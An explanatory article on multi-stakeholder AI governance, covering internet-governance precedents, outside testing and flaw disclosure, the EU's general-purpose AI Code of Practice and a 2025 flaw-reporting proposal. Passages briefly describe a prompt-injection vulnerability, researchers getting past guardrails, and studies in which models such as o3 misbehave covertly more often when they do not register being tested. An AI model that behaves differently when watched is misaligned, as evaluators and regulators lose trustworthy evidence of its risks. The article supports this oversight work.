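# Multi-stakeholder governance of AI and outside reporting of safety and security flaws

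## What multi-stakeholder governance and outside checks on AI are

Multi-stakeholder governance is rule-making or oversight in which companies, governments, researchers and civil society each have a defined role. It differs from regulation by governments alone and from self-regulation by companies. In AI, the term covers a range of arrangements in which outsiders help write the rules for AI companies, report flaws in their products, test their models or audit the companies. Most of this work concerns frontier AI, meaning general-purpose systems that are among the most capable of their time.

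AI governance took much of its vocabulary from two older fields. The idea of giving every affected group a role comes from internet governance, and the routine for reporting a weakness comes from software security, but neither fits AI perfectly.

### Where the word comes from

The usual models for multi-stakeholder governance are two internet bodies. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which dates from 1986, writes the protocols computers use to exchange data. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a California nonprofit, has coordinated domain names and addresses since 1998. Neither used the word "multistakeholder" when it began. According to the Internet Governance Project's *The power to govern ourselves* (2024), a keynote speech, ICANN's founders talked of "privatization", and IETF participants represented only themselves. The word came from United Nations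 summits of the 1990s, which had begun to admit civil society. The internet community adopted it between 2002 and 2005, while governments at another UN summit were disputing ICANN's right to make policy.

The World Summit on the Information Society closed in Tunis in November 2005 with the *Tunis Agenda for the Information Society* (2005), which made the multi-stakeholder approach official. In it, governments defined internet governance as something that they, companies and civil society do together, each "in their respective roles", but they also ranked those roles. Authority over public policy was the sovereign right of states, companies had an important part in technical and economic development, and civil society mattered "especially at community level". According to the keynote, the internet community cheered what was really a setback, because ICANN was already making public policy with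 governments as its advisers, and the new label hid that.

The main complaint in the keynote is that any organisation can invite many people and call itself multi-stakeholder, but the label doesn't specify who makes the decisions. In practice, people use the term to mean at least three different things.

Multi-stakeholder governance sometimes means consultation, where those in charge listen to others and then decide alone. At the Tunis summit, governments agreed to develop public policy "in consultation with all stakeholders". They also asked the UN to convene the Internet Governance Forum, a meeting open to every group, and gave it no oversight function and no power to make binding decisions.

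Elsewhere, multi-stakeholder governance means shared drafting. The IETF has no membership, and anyone may join a working group and argue over the text of a standard. The group settles disputes by "rough consensus", often by humming instead of voting. Nottingham, a long-time editor of web standards, reproduces the working-group rules, under which 51% of a group is not rough consensus, the chair judges whether the group has reached it, and a participant who loses can appeal. But Resnick (2014) complained in *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* that more and more of the body's decisions looked just like votes. A steering group gives final approval to what the working groups draft.

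ICANN goes further and shares the power to decide. The United States government supervised it until October 2016. Since then, an association called the Empowered Community has been able to overrule its board. ICANN names five bodies as the association's voting members, representing individual users, address registries, managers of country domains, governments, and the businesses and other groups concerned with generic domains such as .com. Each body has one vote, including the one for governments, which claimed sovereign authority at Tunis. A decision needs at least three votes in favour and no more than one against, as the trade news site Domain Incite explains, so 3–1 passes and 3–2 fails. ICANN's *Empowered Community* page lists nine powers, among them rejecting the budget and recalling the entire board. Most of these powers are reactive, so the five bodies can stop the board, but the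 board still does the ordinary work.

### Who can afford to take part

The standard objection to open processes is that well-funded companies dominate them. Anyone may join an IETF working group, but only some people have an employer who pays them to do it full-time. *From TCP/IP to MCP* (2026), which compares internet protocols with newer ones for AI agents, reports critics' claims that companies capture the process through employees who take part "as individuals", and that a confrontational style of work shuts out nonprofits. The paper also cites a count in which the most influential tenth of contributors wrote 32% to 42% of draft standards between 2010 and 2019. This is weaker evidence of corporate dominance than it looks, because it counts people rather than firms, and because a small group does a large share of the work in most volunteer projects.

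The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), a standards body that charges a membership fee, is a better test. *Who shapes Web standards?* (2025) compared the W3C's chartered groups with its non-chartered ones on the Gini index, which is 0 when every organisation sends the same number of people and approaches 1 when one organisation sends nearly all of them. The chartered groups scored 0.68 and the others 0.44. Random draws from the non-chartered groups would score 0.68 or higher only 1.1% of the time. The study suggests the membership fee as a cause, but only as a plausible guess. The number of people an organisation sends doesn't directly measure its influence, but several colleagues in one group can make their employer's view sound like the general view.

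Money is only one of the barriers to participation. The National Democratic Institute in Washington (NDI, 2022) found too few voices from outside North America, Europe and China in internet policy, and noted that women, disabled people and those who do not speak English fluently struggle to take part. APC, a network of civil society groups, says participation is increasingly "too onerous or restricted" for organisations like its members.

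Defenders of open processes reply that organisers can weight participation and pay for it. ICANN weights participation through its five votes. A company may send forty people to a meeting, but the body they belong to still has one vote. The IETF draws ten contributors by lottery to sit for a year on a committee that appoints the leadership, and twenty eligible participants can start a process to remove a leader. But one way to become eligible is to attend three of the last five meetings, which takes time that an employer may not cover. The Tunis summit urged international organisations to help people from developing countries take part, but the request came with no budget.

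Weighting also requires someone to define the groups. *Criteria of meaningful stakeholder inclusion in internet governance* gives the example of the World Intellectual Property Organization, which has several groups for governments but only one for companies and civil society together. Because companies and their critics are in the same group, equal votes between groups do little for the critics. The reply to the objection is sound in principle, but it depends on who sets the weights and whether anyone funds the weaker groups.

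Anyone may contribute to the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard created by the AI company Anthropic for connecting AI models to outside tools, but a small group makes the decisions. *From TCP/IP to MCP* found that two "lead maintainers" with lifetime appointments hold ultimate authority, and that six "core maintainers" decide the technical direction.

### Who checks, and what a check is

Outsiders can help write rules, and they can also check whether a company's systems and conduct match its claims. Auditors traditionally sort such checks by who does them. In a first-party check, the developer examines its own system. In a second-party check, a customer examines what it buys. In a third-party check, the examiner is neither the developer nor its customer.

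Some AI researchers instead count a tester hired by the developer as a second party, because a contractor has reasons to please the client. Their concern is reasonable. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) reports on an October 2024 workshop at which Lama Ahmad of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, described its outside evaluations. OpenAI recruited red-teamers, people who attack a system to find out how it fails, worked with specialist assessors such as government AI safety institutes, and supported independent research. OpenAI was involved in all of this work as recruiter, partner or funder, so the label "third party" is weak evidence of independence unless one also knows who chose the tester and who paid.

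Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that a company's own staff can see almost everything but have a conflict of interest, while outsiders may be free of that conflict but often see too little to judge the risk.

The same paper distinguishes four terms that are often used interchangeably. Evaluation measures or describes a property of an AI system or its developer, such as how often a model gives working help with a cyberattack. Verification establishes whether a particular claim is true, such as a company's figure for the computing power it used in training. Assessment is the general term for either or both. An audit is a systematic, evidence-based assessment of a company's claims and practices against stated standards, and for a frontier AI company it relies on non-public information. Audits vary in how much confidence they justify, so the paper also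 proposes four grades of assurance.

Outsiders may report flaws, vulnerabilities or incidents. A flaw is any condition of an AI system that leads to undesirable effects, whether or not an attacker is involved. For example, a chatbot might regularly give the wrong dose for a children's medicine. A vulnerability is a flaw that someone can exploit to break the system's security. An AI assistant has one if hidden text on a web page can make it send private files to a stranger. An incident is an event in which something actually goes wrong, such as the assistant sending those files. People from software tend to say "security" where AI researchers say "safety". Ilona Cohen of HackerOne, a company that runs programmes for reporting vulnerabilities, told the Stanford workshop that she uses "AI security" for protecting the system from the world and "AI safety" for protecting the world from the system.

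### How outsiders report a vulnerability in ordinary software

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure is the practice of reporting a vulnerability privately to those who can fix it and publishing it after an agreed time. Immediate publication helps attackers exploit the flaw before users have a fix, but if the flaw is never published, the vendor can postpone the fix indefinitely.

A well-known case from 2008 went through all the steps. Early that year the American researcher Dan Kaminsky discovered a flaw in the domain name system, the directory that turns a name such as example.com into a numerical address. A server looking up a name accepted the first reply that carried the right transaction number, and there were only 65,536 possible numbers, so an attacker could send forged replies with guessed numbers. If the real reply arrived first, the attacker normally had to wait until the server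 looked up the name again, perhaps hours later. Kaminsky found that an attacker could keep guessing without the wait by making the server look up one made-up name after another in the same domain, and that one successful forgery could redirect the whole domain.

He reported this privately to Paul Vixie, an expert on the software that runs the directory. On 31 March sixteen specialists met at Microsoft's headquarters for triage, the stage in which the recipients of a report confirm that the problem is real, judge how bad it is and work out who has to act. The flaw was in the design of the protocol, so many vendors' products had it. Their fix was to send each query from a randomly chosen port, so that an attacker had to guess a second number. The vendors prepared the fix in secret and released it together on 8 July.

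Kaminsky then withheld the details to give administrators time to install the fix, and planned to publish them at a conference on 6 August. But on 21 July another researcher publicly guessed how the flaw worked, a security firm briefly posted the details, and attack code appeared within days.

The fix was also incomplete because it made the attack much slower but not impossible. A stronger remedy, cryptographic signatures on directory entries, had been available since 2005. According to *From TCP/IP to MCP*, its adoption in 2026 is still in the single-digit percentages.

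### Why the routine fits AI imperfectly

Kaminsky could show the vendors a trick that worked on demand, given a little patience, but AI systems are probabilistic, and the same input can give different outputs. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the testing organisation Humane Intelligence, told the Stanford workshop that this makes it hard to identify both the harm and the mechanism behind it. Suppose a prompt draws a dangerous answer in 2% of attempts. An employee triaging the report who tries the prompt ten times has about an 82% chance of seeing nothing wrong, and may well close the report. Confirming a fix is harder still, because the developer needs roughly 3,000 attempts without a dangerous answer to be 95% confident that the rate has fallen below 0.1%, and those cover only that one prompt.

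A patch to ordinary software often removes the faulty line of code, but an AI developer more often retrains the model or adds a filter. This makes bad answers less frequent but doesn't guarantee there will be none. A rephrased prompt may still produce a bad answer after the original prompt no longer does, and the next version of the model may behave differently again.

People can disagree about what counts as a flaw. *From TCP/IP to MCP* recounts how the firm OX Security disclosed in April 2026 that MCP's official software kits pass a command from a configuration file straight to the operating system without checking it. Anyone able to alter that file could run code of their choice, and every server built on the kits inherits the behaviour. Anthropic answered that this was not a vulnerability, because the protocol assumes trustworthy configurations and the developer of the host application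 is responsible for the safeguards. One proposed fix would have broken the way every existing server of that type starts. The two sides disagreed about whether the protocol needed fixing even though the issue involved only ordinary code. Agreement is likely to be harder when the alleged flaw is in a model's behaviour, such as a biased answer or an over-friendly tone.

A single flaw can also affect many companies. Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, said at the workshop that he did not know whom to tell when a vulnerability in a model's programming interface also affects every business that builds on it. His procedure was essentially to write a research paper and post it online. Some attacks also work on competing developers' models, so a private report to one company leaves the others exposed.

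Some workshop participants did not see AI as very different from other software. Casey Ellis, founder of the bug-reporting company Bugcrowd, considered the search for AI vulnerabilities very similar to the search for software ones. Lauren McIlvenny of Carnegie Mellon University estimated that secure development practices would have prevented about half of the vulnerabilities she had seen in AI systems, and urged people to fix problems and stop arguing over definitions. The existing software routine probably works well for that half. But the MCP dispute suggests that definitions are harder to avoid than she hoped, because whoever defines a flaw also decides who has to fix it. Avijit Ghosh of the AI company Hugging Face presented "coordinated flaw disclosure", which adapts the software routine to AI and includes an adjudication process for such disputes. A 2025 proposal added a standard report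 form.

### Six questions for any outside check

Brundage and colleagues observe that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information. An outside check can therefore look independent while the company makes most of the choices. Six questions help identify these choices, and the answers differ greatly across the arrangements of 2024 to 2026.

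1. Who takes part? Open participation, as at the IETF, brings in different people from an invitation list, and either may leave out those whom the system affects.
2. Who picks the outsider? A company that can choose among assessors can look for a lenient one.
3. Who pays? An assessor who lives on the company's fees has something to lose from a harsh report, and one without any funding may not be able to do the work.
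4. What may the outsider see? With black-box access a tester can only send inputs and read outputs. Gray-box access adds some of the model's internals, and white-box access opens all of them. Company records and interviews with staff are a separate matter again.
5. Who decides what the public learns? The company may have a right to remove passages, or to hold back the report altogether.
6. Who must act on the findings? A law or contract may oblige the company to respond. Without one, the company can dispute the finding, as Anthropic did over MCP, and leave the remedy to others.

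## The European Union's code of practice, written by many parties

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, entered into force on 1 August 2024. It requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, which are roughly harms large enough to affect public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act leaves most of the method open, and the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice supplies it. According to the European Commission's web page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, companies that adhere to the Code can show they comply with less paperwork and more legal certainty than those using other methods. The Commission also describes the Code as the product of a multi-stakeholder process.

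### Who wrote it and who approved it

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI, invited participants on 30 July 2024 and closed the list on 25 August. Model providers, businesses that build on their models, industry associations, civil society groups, rightsholders and academics could all apply, but a small organisation had under four weeks, mostly in August, to notice the call. Nearly 1,000 people attended the online opening meeting on 30 September, according to the European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), and a parallel consultation drew almost 430 submissions.

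The participants divided into four working groups. One covered transparency and copyright, and the other three covered systemic risk assessment, technical safeguards and company governance. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the AI Office picked the chairs and vice-chairs from independent experts who had put themselves forward. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), the nine chairs and vice-chairs of the three groups on systemic risk, wrote the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Participants could comment in meetings, or in writing within two weeks, but did not vote on the text.

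The first draft came out in November 2024, the second on 19 December and the third on 11 March 2025. The final version was due in May but appeared on 10 July.

Model providers also had their own meetings with the chairs in each drafting round. The first took place on 23 October 2024, before there was a draft. According to the European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024), the meeting followed the Chatham House rule, which bars attributing remarks to a speaker or company. The AI Office would send high-level minutes to all the other participants, so civil society groups could learn roughly what the companies had argued.

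Under the AI Office's *Call for Expression of Interest General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), the Office and the AI Board, which represents the member states, would judge whether the Code was adequate. If the Office found it inadequate, the Commission could write common rules itself. The Commission and the Board later confirmed that the Code was adequate. In practice this was a consultation, but independent experts drafted the text instead of officials or companies. The chairs did not have to reach anything like the IETF's rough consensus.

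### How the external-assessment duty changed

The duty to let outsiders test a model helps show who influenced the text, because companies had an obvious reason to resist it. Under the first draft, companies would ensure "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment" by, for example, the AI Office and suitable third parties. The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large-scale models* highlighted this as a new feature. The drafters had not settled the details and asked participants when such testing would be appropriate and who would count as a suitable evaluator.

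The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) tied external assessment more closely to paperwork. Companies had to have evaluators ready before the final training run, including external ones "where appropriate", and attach any external assessors' reports to the Model Report, the safety file they prepare for the AI Office. The drafters also dropped a rule that this file had to match the one the company used for its own decisions, and instead required it to include the reasoning behind the decision. Their explanation, printed next to the change, shows that they were responding to comments. Some respondents had objected that the rule was onerous and that legal departments might start demanding strict approval before staff could research systemic risks.

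In submissions in early 2025, industry complained that the second draft's demands for time, computing budgets and "non-restrictive" access went far beyond existing practice. After the third draft, industry asked the chairs to make external assessment optional and to encourage it only where a model posed more risk than existing ones, the provider lacked the expertise to assess that risk itself, and qualified assessors were available.

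Contrary to what industry wanted, the final Code makes external evaluation the default, even for companies with their own expertise. The other two conditions resemble exceptions in the final text, which exempts models no riskier than existing ones and companies that cannot find an evaluator. The resemblance doesn't prove that lobbying produced these exceptions, since the drafters could have arrived at them on their own.

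The final text includes a firm promise of protection from retaliation, which the first draft listed only as something that independent testing after release "could include". But the final text no longer names the AI Office as a tester. It requires open-ended testing without requiring that outsiders do it, whereas the first draft gave civil society and academia as examples of who might do open-ended red-teaming. The first draft also required companies to state when a release would need outside input or authorisation. They now have to describe only whether outside input influences the decision, and how.

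### The complaints

*Looming challenges for the EU AI Act's Code of Practice*, published by the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), objected that providers made up only about 4% of participants although the Code was addressed to them. It argued that providers had the expertise and that other stakeholders might "hijack the process". Their small share, about 40 of a thousand participants, didn't matter because participants did not vote. Providers also had private workshops, a channel that the other 96% lacked. The Commission justified the workshops by saying that providers are the Code's main addressees, which was also the basis of the complaint.

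Civil society's main complaint was about the Code's content. *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), from the digital rights group CDT, pointed out that the third draft had moved discrimination and privacy to an optional list, although the AI Act's definition of systemic risk expressly covers fundamental rights. The chairs planned extra workshops for civil society and downstream businesses in that last round, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025). The final text only partly addresses the complaint. Companies must consider risks to fundamental rights when listing their own systemic risks, but only four risks are compulsory for everyone: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. CDT's objection therefore still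 has force, because the Code does not require a company to let an outsider test for discrimination if the company concludes that discrimination is not a systemic risk of its model.

Miles Brundage, who has also written on AI auditing, took a middle position in *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. He thought the changes between drafts showed the feedback process was working reasonably well, despite an "insane schedule" for the chairs. His view seems about right for the external-assessment duty. Comments changed the text, but the people with the most direct access to the chairs were those the duty would burden.

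### When a company must bring in outsiders

A company must carry out a full risk assessment before it puts a model on the EU market. For each systemic risk, independent external evaluators must test the model in addition to the company's own staff. To count as independent, an evaluator must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the company, and the company must not control its conclusions. The company picks the evaluator and must explain its choice to the AI Office. It must also supply computing power and engineering support, but the Code sets no rule on fees. A single paid contract probably would not make an evaluator fail the independence test, but getting most of its income from one company presumably would.

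There are two exceptions. One is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The other is for a company that cannot find a qualified evaluator despite searching early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days. That company must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

Suppose a company wants to release model B, a cheaper relative of its model A, which has been on sale since spring 2025. A can serve as the reference without having gone through the Code's assessment, because models already on the market when the Code appeared qualify if the company knows them well and has no reasonable grounds to think their risks are unacceptable. The company then compares the two models one risk at a time. It must not foresee B causing harm in a materially different way from A, B must score no higher than A on up-to-date,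 lightweight benchmarks, and there must be no known difference between the models that would materially increase the risk.

Suppose B does no better than A on tests of hacking, biology and persuasion, but completes 38% of long autonomous tasks, compared with 30% for A. The company can claim the exception for the first three subjects but needs an outside evaluator for loss of control. It might still argue that the eight-point increase is "minor" and has no material effect on risk, in which case the Code allows the company to disregard it. If B can also operate a web browser and A cannot, the exception may not apply to cyberattacks either, whatever the scores, because the new tool could make attacks easier.

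To use this exception, a company makes the safety comparison itself and then justifies it to the AI Office. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) therefore overstates the requirement when it describes the model as "already proven comparably safe". The justification may also come after the deadline, because a company that the Office considers to be acting in good faith may send its full Model Report up to 15 business days late, with an interim report in the meantime. The interim report must cover whether external evaluators informed the decision to release, but need not include the case for the exception. If A later loses its status as a safe reference, the company has six months to find another one or do the assessments it skipped.

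The exception is unlikely to cover a new flagship model, because a model that beats its predecessors on the relevant tests does not qualify. It is better suited to smaller or slightly modified models, for which a new outside evaluation of every release would be expensive and probably reveal little.

### Testing after release, and publication

Samwald and colleagues added a second duty that applies once a model is on the market. Unless the same safety exception applies, a company must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on sale and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. The company selects the evaluators from those who apply, using criteria it has published.

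The evaluators also get a safe harbor, under which the company may not retaliate against them, legally or technically, for their testing or for publishing what they find, as long as they don't deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger the public or use their findings as threats. They must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, which may delay publication by at most 30 business days except in unusual cases, such as when publication would materially increase the risk. The company may not train its models on the evaluators' tests without permission.

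Evaluators who test a model before release control the publication of their findings, subject to confidentiality obligations. The AI Office receives the Model Report without redactions, except those required by national security law. The public is entitled only to a summary, with sensitive commercial and security details removed, and only where the summary is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

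A company may proceed with a release only if it judges the risks acceptable, by criteria it sets itself. An outside evaluator's bad result does not block the release by itself, but the company must tell the AI Office whether and how outside evaluators informed its decision.

### How much access is adequate

The Code entitles evaluators to "adequate" access, information and time. Where appropriate, this includes the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering) and its activations (the internal numerical states behind an answer). The Code counts 20 business days or more as enough time for most evaluations. It defines "appropriate" as whatever suits the purpose, whether that is best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative, which leaves companies and evaluators much room to disagree.

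*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three Access Levels to match those three standards. The levels describe what an evaluator receives, unlike the AI Assurance Levels, which grade how much confidence an audit gives.

| Access Level | Standard in the Code | Access to the model | Examples of information | Time |
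|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, black-box | Best practice | Inputs and outputs, chain of thought, versions with fewer safeguards | System prompt, safeguards and their measured performance | At least 20 business days |
| AL2, gray-box | State of the art | AL1 plus further training of the model, output probabilities, safety-filter responses | AL1 plus the company's own testing methods, tool settings | At least 20 business days |
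| AL3, white-box | More innovative | AL2 plus full access to activations, gradients and safety filters | AL2 plus a breakdown of training data, full internal test reports | More than 20 business days |

Each higher level of access makes evaluators less likely to miss a dangerous ability. To estimate how often a model gives a rare answer, an evaluator with AL1 access has to ask repeatedly, while one with AL2 access can read the probabilities the model assigns to its possible outputs and get a steadier estimate from fewer attempts. Further training can bring out abilities that safety training has only suppressed. Greater access also creates a security risk, since someone with the output probabilities may be able to work out the model's size and parts of its design. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage this risk by keeping the model on their own servers and letting evaluators use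 it through a controlled interface. They also think AL2 access is already feasible.

The paper's match between levels and standards is less certain than it appears in the table. The Code defines best practice as what providers already accept, but the paper reports that the external evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had only about a week. So even AL1 partly reflects an interpretation of what the Code requires rather than what companies do. The paper partly acknowledges this, noting that its levels rest on public information about access and that the Code is open to interpretation. AL1 is also arguably too low for most frontier models. According to one of the Code's recitals, which guide its interpretation, appropriate measures will often have to reach at least the state of the art unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. On the paper's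 mapping, that would make AL2 the usual minimum.

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), a policy post by an evaluator that specialises in AI deception, goes further. It addresses evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. In one experiment, researchers edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3. When they removed passages that mentioned a possible test, the model's rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. An evaluator with ordinary black-box access could not have run this experiment, because it requires editing the reasoning.

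A model may recognise a test without saying so in its chain of thought, so reading the chain of thought doesn't solve the problem either. When Anthropic examined the internal states of Claude Mythos Preview, it found signs of unspoken evaluation awareness at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for awareness that the model put into words. Apollo therefore wants evaluators to have access to activations by default wherever they can reasonably suspect such behaviour. If a company can dampen a model's awareness of being tested, its external evaluators should be able to do the same.

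Apollo has an interest here, since it does this kind of work for AI companies. Its instruction to assume that evaluation awareness is always present and always affects the results also goes well beyond a measured 6.5%. But the o3 result is hard to dismiss, because a safety test that halves the misbehaviour it is meant to measure is a poor basis for releasing a model. As far as Charnock and colleagues could tell, outsiders had not yet tried white-box testing on closed models as of January 2026, so how much it would add in practice is uncertain.

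Apollo's most workable proposal is to give external evaluators access functionally equivalent to what the company's own testers used, unless the company can show that the evaluators don't need it. This parity rule avoids having to define the state of the art every year. The Code arguably partly does this already, because it applies the same list of resources to internal and external teams.

### Reporting serious incidents

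Companies must also report serious incidents to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities. The deadline runs from the day the company learns that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough.

- Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure: 2 days.
- A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights or a model copying itself out of secure storage: 5 days.
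- A death: 10 days.
- Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law: 15 days.

The first report covers what happened, who was harmed, the model's part in it and the company's response. The company must then send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report analyzing the cause within 60 days after that. Outsiders mainly supply information. Companies must tell users, downstream businesses and other third parties about any direct reporting channels, and must look for incidents in the press, research papers and incident databases. The Code does not require companies to publish the reports or notify the victims.

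### Signatures and enforcement

By April 2026, the European Commission had listed 28 companies that had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Many of the others are small firms to which the safety chapter probably doesn't apply. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list. Companies that refuse to sign must still comply with the AI Act and show their compliance some other way.

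The Commission has been able to enforce these rules only since 2 August 2026. It can fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. After two months, it is too early to tell how strictly the Commission will interpret words such as "adequate" and "minor". Until it rules on them, what evaluators get will depend largely on how companies interpret those words.

Governments control more of the process at the United Nations. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of forty experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Secretary-General proposes the experts after an open call, but the Assembly, where only states vote, appoints them. The panel summarises evidence without prescribing policy. Companies and civil society can speak at the Dialogue, which has no binding power. Governments also made the final decision on the EU's Code, but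 independent experts wrote the rules that a regulator now applies.

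## The 2025 proposal for reporting flaws in AI systems

The EU's Code protects evaluators whom a company has selected. Many other people find flaws in AI systems, and they often don't know whom to tell or whether the company will punish them for looking. In March 2025, 34 authors led by Shayne Longpre, a doctoral student at MIT, proposed a reporting system for them. Their paper, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, takes its main ideas from software security. It calls for a standard report form, company programmes that welcome reports and protect the people who send them, and a central body that passes each report on to every affected developer.

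Longpre and Appel (2025) write in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, a summary of the paper, that many researchers never report the flaws they find, and that others tell one developer but not the other companies with the same problem. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) adds that people either email the developer discreetly and hear nothing more, or shame the company on social media. Longpre objects that neither approach ensures a fix.

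These claims rest on researchers' experience, since nobody can count the flaws that stay unreported. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) provide some later support in *FLARE-AI*. They write that researchers asked them several times where to report a flaw that affected more than one developer, and that the answer was often "several places", each with its own form.

Cohen and Sherrets write in *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure* that the proposal built on discussions at a workshop led by Stanford, MIT and Princeton. Both work for HackerOne and are among the proposal's 34 authors, as is Casey Ellis of Bugcrowd. Both firms run the kind of reporting platform that the proposal recommends and would probably gain customers if AI companies followed it.

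### The 2024 safe-harbor letter

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues had already asked for legal protection in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). They showed that the terms of service of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others forbade much of what a tester has to do, such as getting past a model's safety guardrails. A company could sue a researcher or close their account without giving a reason.

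The authors knew that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research, but withheld most details to protect the researchers. They do describe the case of a co-author, the artist Reid Southen. He had reported that Midjourney's image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem", and the company repeatedly suspended his account without warning. Such suspensions can cost a researcher hundreds of dollars in lost fees, and blocks on credit cards and email addresses make it hard to open a new account.

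Two American laws add to the risk. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a company sue someone who uses a computer without authorisation or beyond the access they have. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act lets it sue someone who gets around a technical barrier protecting copyrighted work. The paper's examples of legal pressure come mostly from computer security. But OpenAI had already alleged that the *New York Times*'s research into its model amounted to hacking, in an attempt to get the newspaper's copyright suit dismissed.

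Signatories of an open letter published with the paper asked companies to offer a legal safe harbor to good-faith researchers who follow established disclosure rules. They also asked companies to let independent reviewers judge researchers' applications for access, so that companies could not pick their own evaluators (both requests are reproduced in DailyAI's *Researchers join open letter advocating for independent AI evaluations*, 2024). More than 300 people had signed the letter when ETCentric published *Researchers Call for Safe Harbor for the Evaluation of AI Tools*. In June 2024, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre complained in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* that Congress encouraged protection for security research but not yet for AI safety research.

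Before the paper was published, OpenAI read a draft and extended its safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", though the paper still described the scope as ambiguous. In *A safe harbor for AI evaluation and red teaming*, a blog post launching the letter, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues named Cohere as the other partial exception. It allowed "intentional stress testing" of its system but made no explicit legal promise. Meta and Anthropic protected only security research at that point, and kept "final and sole discretion" over whether a researcher had acted in good faith. By August 2024 Anthropic also had an invitation-only bounty for safety flaws, although there is no evidence that the letter prompted it.

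The broadest change came from HackerOne, a platform rather than a developer. In January 2026 it published the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard set of protections that companies can offer to people who test their AI systems (HackerOne, 2026). CyberScoop reports that it also covers AI safety research and work on unintended behaviour. The protections apply only if the company whose system is being tested has adopted them.

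### What the report form asks

Under the 2025 proposal, a report identifies the system, gives the time, describes the flaw and how to reproduce it, lists the policies the flaw violates, and includes tags that help the recipient set priorities. If the flaw is in a model's answers, the report should also state how often relevant prompts produce bad answers.

Longpre's group then turned this outline into an online form called FLARE-AI. They consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The form opens with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The first two answers determine which questions follow. If the third answer is yes, the form stops the ordinary submission and directs the reporter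 to the proper authorities, because possessing or sending the evidence may be a crime.

| The form asks for | Reason |
|---|---|
| Model, version and route of access (website, programming interface or another company's product) | A developer offers one model in many versions and products, and must know which one to fix |
| Time, and an identifier for the session | Staff can find the conversation in their logs |
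| Reporter's country | Companies' legal duties vary from place to place |
| Description, with a note on each attached file | Staff can see what each piece of evidence is meant to show |
| Steps to reproduce the flaw, and its frequency | Staff can confirm it and tell a pattern from a one-off error |
| Policy it may violate | Legal and compliance staff can use the report; "may" avoids suggesting that the reporter did something wrong |
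| Type of harm and people affected | The report can go to the right team |
| Severity for individuals and for society, separately | A model's habit of flattering users may be minor for one person and serious across millions |
| Suspected cause | Security staff can match it to known types of weakness, though outsiders often can only guess |
| An attacker's aims and necessary access, if misuse is possible | Staff can judge how easily someone could exploit the flaw |
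| Plans to publish, or earlier publication | Staff can judge how urgent the report is |

The form is a compromise between the short one reporters wanted and the long one recipients wanted. It has up to 30 fields, six of them compulsory, and reporters may leave out their contact details. Anonymity protects people who fear retaliation, but makes it harder for the company to ask them questions or agree on a publication date.

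Longpre and colleagues also compared 12 existing reporting systems, which had between 7 and 53 fields each. Only three accepted anonymous reports. Most recorded the model's name but had no standard field for its version or how it was accessed. Only two asked about publication, although recipients said this information was critical for setting priorities.

### Company programmes and their legal promises

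Many companies offer only an email address for reports. Longpre and Appel want companies to provide an interface through which a researcher can report anonymously and stay in touch while the company reproduces and fixes the flaw. They also want each company to publish its rules for testers. Existing bounty programmes often accept only security flaws, and Longpre and Appel would add safety and trustworthiness flaws. They encourage companies to pay for reports, but researchers who report to a company without a bounty are not paid.

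The 2024 paper contains legal wording for a company to adopt. If a researcher has followed the company's published rules, the company makes four promises:

- It will not bring a claim under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act for getting around its technical protections.
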